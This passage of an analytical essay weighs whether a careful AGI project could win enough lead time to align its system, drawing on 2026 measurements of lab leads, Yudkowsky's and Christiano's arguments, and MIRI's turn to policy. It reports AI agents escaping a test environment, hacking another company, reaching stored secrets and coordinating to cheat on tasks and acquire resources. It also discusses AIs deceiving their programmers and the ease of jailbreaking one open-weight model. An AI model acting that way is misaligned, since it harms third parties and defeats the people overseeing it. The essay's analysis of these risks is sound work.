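The concentration of power is a deeper problem, because whoever commands the first AGI would have a veto over everything people later did with it. That is why the document strongly emphasizes the commanders' values. Mitchell Porter objected in the comments that this amounts to a plan to take over the world and decide afterwards what to do with it. Anyone with the power to stop all other AGI projects "becomes a kind of world government", he wrote, and would be greatly tempted to use the AGI for other purposes.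 He preferred to work out, before AGI exists, how to build an AI that acts on humanity's extrapolated wishes, and to spread that knowledge so that whoever builds AGI first can use it.

Bensinger replied that past conquests are a misleading comparison. Inaction would not have killed everyone in those cases, and the winners were fighting over a limited prize, whereas he expected AGI to bring more than enough for everyone. He accepted that the plan carried serious moral hazards, whoever ran the AGI. He also said that Porter's alternative would take just as much control over the world's future and leave less time to decide what that future should be.

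Bensinger is right about Porter's alternative, but his reply doesn't provide a check on the commanders. He imagined the operators holding a long debate with the rest of the world before anyone settled the long-run future, but none of the six dimensions would oblige them to hold it or make the project answerable to anyone outside it. Inside the project, an adequate board accepts that the technical leaders may destroy the system to stop a release, and the technical lead has almost unlimited authority. So the main safeguard against abuse is the character of a few people, whom outsiders can't observe because the project is closed.

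### How long are the leads in 2026?

Nobody can directly measure how far the leading laboratory is ahead in the race to AGI. Researchers do measure how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which people can use only through the developer. This lag roughly indicates how long a leader has before almost anyone can run a comparable system with its safeguards removed.

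Public closed models have only a short lead over open-weight ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the date when a public closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 (*Open-weight models*) and later put the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete.

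Hacking ability spreads a little more slowly. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and on simulated company networks that a model had to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

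The leading companies seem to be even closer to one another. On 30 April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave OpenAI's best model 60 points on a general index, Google's and Anthropic's 57 each, and the best open-weight models 54. OpenAI's lead over its nearest rivals was thus half its lead over the open-weight models, which would suggest a couple of months if points translated evenly into time.

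These leads are much shorter than the two years Yudkowsky asked for. A 93-day lead would barely cover a pivotal act that took three months, even if alignment added no time. If a careless project needed only one year to build AGI, a careful one would still need a lead of more than nine months.

These gaps are an imperfect measure of a lead, and the true lead can be longer, partly because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. By the time of the April index, for example, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability that it gave only to selected defenders, but the 57 points belonged to a different model. Still, to have a two-year lead, a company three months ahead in public would need private models about 21 months ahead of its released ones, and even further ahead if its rivals were also holding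 models back.

Public benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because developers tune their models to the questions they can see. A ten-month lag would just satisfy the one-year case.

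The true lead could also be shorter because the first developer unwilling to hold back could be a closed competitor a few weeks behind. The figures also depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights, and the lag grew to 93 days because no better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days. All of these figures describe followers who can study, query and imitate a leader's products. A project that released nothing might be harder to follow, as Yudkowsky argued, but no current figure measures how much harder.

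Mythos Preview is a small example of a company trying to use a lead. Anthropic restricted access to it in April 2026 so that trusted defenders could repair important software first, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that Zhipu AI had released a model with similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards. In their tests, simple techniques got past its refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. Defenders had done useful work in those five months but had not finished, since attackers can still exploit any flaw that nobody has found or patched. Anthropic had kept the weights of Mythos Preview private but announced what the model could do, which is the second step on Yudkowsky's scale of disclosure. It is unclear whether the announcement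 helped Zhipu AI.

A rival can also shorten a lead by taking some of the leader's work. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes that let researchers move a model's reasoning traces, the record of its intermediate steps, from one model to another. With such traces, a rival could train an imitation more cheaply and would not need the original model's weights.

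Security inside the laboratories also looks weaker than Yudkowsky's adequate level. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The incident doesn't show that a foreign government has stolen model weights, but a company whose own test agents can get that far would probably struggle to keep out a major intelligence service. Selling access to models adds to the exposure, because a company can keep an unreleased model on isolated machines but not one it sells over the internet.

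## Why did Yudkowsky conclude that the plan would fail, and what replaced it?

By September 2021 Yudkowsky no longer thought that a lead would save anyone. In an online chat that month, a participant asked whether his grim outlook came mainly from technical or social difficulties. He answered that the difficulties were mainly technical, because even a handful of projects that cooperated well would not know how to align an AGI powerful enough to stop the next group, which would reach AGI three months to two years later. A participant objected that humanity could in principle agree not to build AGI, so the failure was one of coordination. Yudkowsky replied that he was assuming levels of coordination that were remotely plausible on Earth, and that given those, the problem was technical.

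In 2017 Yudkowsky had thought that a project with a long enough lead could take the added time alignment required. Now he said the field was waiting for a miracle to make alignment possible at all, even for a developer who kept its AGI from spreading and had two years to work on it. He still expected alignment to add time after such a miracle, because turning the idea into a working system would take some minimum amount of work. The lead L has to exceed the added time D plus the time to act A, and his new position was, in effect, that nobody could estimate D.

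### The failure of MIRI's own research

In the 2017 outline, MIRI's role was to steer the field towards designs that people could understand and align. That year it started a research programme, most of it private, to find new foundations for AI that didn't depend on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train today's neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

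MIRI stopped the work partly because Soares thought it was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive, and that it was better to look for something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI systems. Some researchers left, others tried to rescue the programme, and the leadership looked for new ideas. The leadership had no obvious alternative to join, since it was just as pessimistic about nearly every alignment proposal from outside MIRI.

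The research needed more years than the researchers thought they had, which was the added-time problem on a small scale. The failure is much weaker evidence that no method exists. Paul Christiano made this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, arguing that society had spent very little effort on alignment and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI had also failed to find a formula for an agent that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to cause the shutdown. Christiano didn't think this was much evidence about whether such an agent is possible.

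### The list of lethalities

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of lethalities, 43 points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. He would have counted it as a success if an AGI carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought alignment was solvable in principle. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

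The textbook makes his position clearer than the 2017 analogies do. Most of those analogies were about the work of building something carefully, such as testing and review. In the 2022 account, careful building might take only months once people had the right ideas, and the lethal part is finding those ideas. Scientists normally find them by trying things for decades and seeing them fail.

AGI developers can learn from failures in weak systems, but at some point they run an AI at a level where misalignment would be fatal. If they make a mistake on this first critical try, nobody will be left to correct it. They also can't delay that try for long, because Yudkowsky expected five more actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software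 stopped completely worldwide.

If a laboratory builds only weak, safe systems, its rivals can still build dangerous ones. Yudkowsky compared such a weak system to a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He argued that somebody therefore has to align an AGI strong enough for a pivotal act, and he used "burn all GPUs" as a rough measure of the strength required.

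Yudkowsky denied that there are any pivotal weak acts, meaning pivotal acts that an AI too weak to be dangerous could perform. Stopping every other project takes a lot of power, and if people can't do it today, they need a system that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves. They also can't train that system entirely on safe practice runs, because they can't make a thousand failed attempts at an act like burning all the world's GPUs. Having people check the AI's plan wouldn't solve this, because a useful plan would rely on facts about the world that they don't know, so they couldn't trace all its consequences. They could do that only if the AI were much weaker than humans in that field.

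Yudkowsky thought better tools for looking inside a model would not be enough. If researchers discovered that a medium-strength model was planning to kill them, they could refuse to run it, but they wouldn't know how to build a stronger model that wasn't planning the same thing. A less careful laboratory would still catch up two years later. Training the model until the tools stopped detecting such plans would make matters worse in one respect, because it would partly reward bad thoughts that the tools couldn't detect.

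Yudkowsky concluded that there was no plan. In his view, a world that was going to survive would have had a written one decades earlier. Only some of this argument depends on alignment taking extra time:

| Point on the list | Does it depend on added time? |
|---|---|
| 3: people can't correct a fatal error on the first critical try | No; it would hold for a project with no rivals |
| 4: five more actors catch up within two years | The forecast doesn't, but the deadline only matters if alignment takes longer than that |
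| 5 and 6: weak systems leave rivals free, so somebody must stop them | Partly; if alignment cost no time, fewer rivals would skip it, but some might still see no need for it |
| 7, 11 and 30: no pivotal act is weak, safely trainable or checkable | No |
| 26: detecting misalignment doesn't cure it | Yes; the danger is that a rival arrives before the repair is finished |
| 42: nobody has a plan | No |

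An unlimited lead would resolve points 4 and 26 but not point 3. Yudkowsky thought that a deadline with unlimited retries would be terrifying, and so would a single try with unlimited time. The added-time thesis is therefore less important in 2022 than it was in 2017. It matters less than the claim that what developers learn from safe systems won't carry over to dangerous ones. For example, he guessed that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence would appear only after AIs had begun to deceive their programmers, when the programmers could no longer trust what they saw.

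### Christiano's replies, and the evidence of 2026

Christiano accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. He objected that Yudkowsky often conflated this with the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers have toy models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding networks that their tools don't yet meet. They can also study deception in advance and, if they solve it, move on to later problems. Christiano also didn't expect a sudden jump from harmless systems to dangerous ones, since developers keep training their models as the models gradually become more capable.

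Yudkowsky thought that the critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder. A company can sell a valuable product without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to do so in time.

The events of summer 2026 support both halves of this reply. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of them coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This gave researchers a large, real example of misaligned behaviour from systems that could not kill everyone, which is the kind of warning Christiano expected. But OpenAI was slow to share what had happened. It disclosed the events only at the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that things had been much worse than the first announcements implied.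 The events also don't settle whether the lessons will transfer, because an agent that people caught is poor evidence about one that can avoid detection.

Christiano's second reply was that by the time AI systems can double the pace of AI research, they should be able to greatly speed up alignment research too. He didn't think this solved the problem, since people who can't solve alignment have no guarantee that their AIs can. He concluded only that self-improvement need not make AI lethal while alignment research makes no progress.

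In a race, though, an equal speed-up for everyone doesn't help the careful project and may hurt it. Suppose the careful project has a lead of 30 months, an added time of 24 months and a protective act that takes three. It finishes with three months to spare. Now suppose AI doubles the pace of research everywhere, and the rival's lag is simply a backlog of research. The lead shrinks to 15 months and the added time to 12. If the act still takes three months, because it involves building things or persuading people, the project has no time to spare. It gains only if AI speeds up alignment more than capabilities, or if the project can keep its best research AI away from rivals.

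Yudkowsky claimed that people can't verify a pivotal plan. Christiano replied that checking is much easier than inventing. He seems right about most of the work an AI researcher would hand in, such as a proof or a program that has to run faster. An alignment method is harder to check, because the decisive test is how a system behaves once it could overpower its operators, and nobody can run that test in advance. Reviewers can examine the reasoning and the experiments on weaker systems, so this reply is only as strong as the earlier one about learning from weaker systems.

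Christiano himself has become more worried. In Patel's November interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He expected better grading of AI work and fixes for "reward hacks" (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope was that AIs would find the solution during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. He gave the same reply in 2022, but there is now much less time for it to work. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives his estimate of a disastrous outcome as 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

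Even odds are still far better than Yudkowsky's, but he and Christiano now hold similar views on secrecy. Christiano wants laboratories to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their model weights and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal the system in the middle of the intelligence explosion, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Yudkowsky had almost the same worry in 2021, though he also listed Russia and France as likely thieves.

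### MIRI turns to governments

During the 2021 chat, someone suggested making the public afraid of AGI research to make it harder for every project to proceed. Yudkowsky asked what purpose a delay of three months or two years would serve if everyone died at the end of it. He also expected the fear to backfire by leading officials to decide that their own country had to build AGI first. A government project seemed to him even more hopeless than DeepMind.

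Eighteen months later, in *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, enforced by an international agreement. MIRI as an organisation changed its strategy in the same way in 2023. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, published in January 2024. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public and politicians had also taken the risk more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was *Time*'s most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Senator Schumer opened by asking the guests for their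 probability of doom.

MIRI's main aim became an international agreement among the major governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. It kept some alignment research going but ranked it below policy and communications. In autumn 2023 most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive, and their median answer was nine years.

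MIRI still wanted to end the "acute risk period," as Bourgon put it. In 2017 the most likely actor was a project with an aligned AGI and a lead, but now governments had to act before anyone had an AGI. If a halt holds back every careless project for H years while alignment research continues, the careful side needs L + H to exceed D + A, so a long enough halt could make up for having no lead. But if nobody can estimate D, no fixed number of years is certain to be enough. This fits MIRI's proposed terms, under which the halt lasts until humanity's understanding has changed drastically and people can keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands.

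By then MIRI also had an answer to Yudkowsky's question about what a delay is for. He and Soares believe that people shouldn't attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather use the time to enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people. In the older thinking, a limited AGI might have uploaded the researchers, but now the uploading has to come first, without an AGI's help. One commenter on the update argued that researchers should start building the field at once, because a pause might be short or fragile. Another replied that uploading seemed many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years off.

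Yudkowsky's 2022 list made an exception for a complete worldwide stop to hardware and software progress, but he didn't think that option was available. MIRI has since moved towards the view of critics such as Critch and Christiano, who preferred working through governments to having a laboratory carry out a pivotal act, though it hasn't adopted their optimism. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to.

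Not everyone agreed with the change. One commenter predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. A dissenting note in the update argued that MIRI's greater advantage was still in research, and that technical work on safety standards would persuade regulators and laboratories more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. That seems a fair criticism of an organisation whose staff had mostly been technical, though it assumes there is time for standards to mature.

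MIRI kept to the new course in its later publications. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Their five key points do not include having a careful developer build superintelligence first. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title drops the distinction between careful and careless projects that the added-time thesis began with. The book became a bestseller, and Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress the following January.

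### A speed limit instead of a halt

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has meanwhile accepted part of the premise. In September 2026 he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In late November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). There he denied that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, which is roughly the role the 2017 outline gave to a careful project. He wants Anthropic's example to move the rest of the industry towards safer practices. He admitted that this works better if Anthropic is among the leading developers, and that being one also accelerates the field.

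Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes people can build AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He instead proposed a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, that an agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI development, estimated the effect of the wait in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. On the generous assumption that the wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are medians of very wide distributions. The added-time thesis implies at least six months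 of extra alignment work even if the careless path takes only one year, so the wait would provide only part of the time needed in the smallest case unless the agency lengthened it.

Anthropic also started a voluntary 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. If it stayed at 14 days throughout, Lifland would expect it to delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 km/h when the only sensible thing is to stop. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical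 level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

If Anthropic voluntarily waits alone, the delay shortens its lead, which may be only weeks or a few months. A law that binds every American company slows them all and leaves their order unchanged, but it still reduces their lead over China.

Lifland thinks a domestic speed limit can't be enough because of China. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research, and the American lead is much shorter than that. This is the added-time argument again, applied to countries instead of companies. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to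 slow China down.
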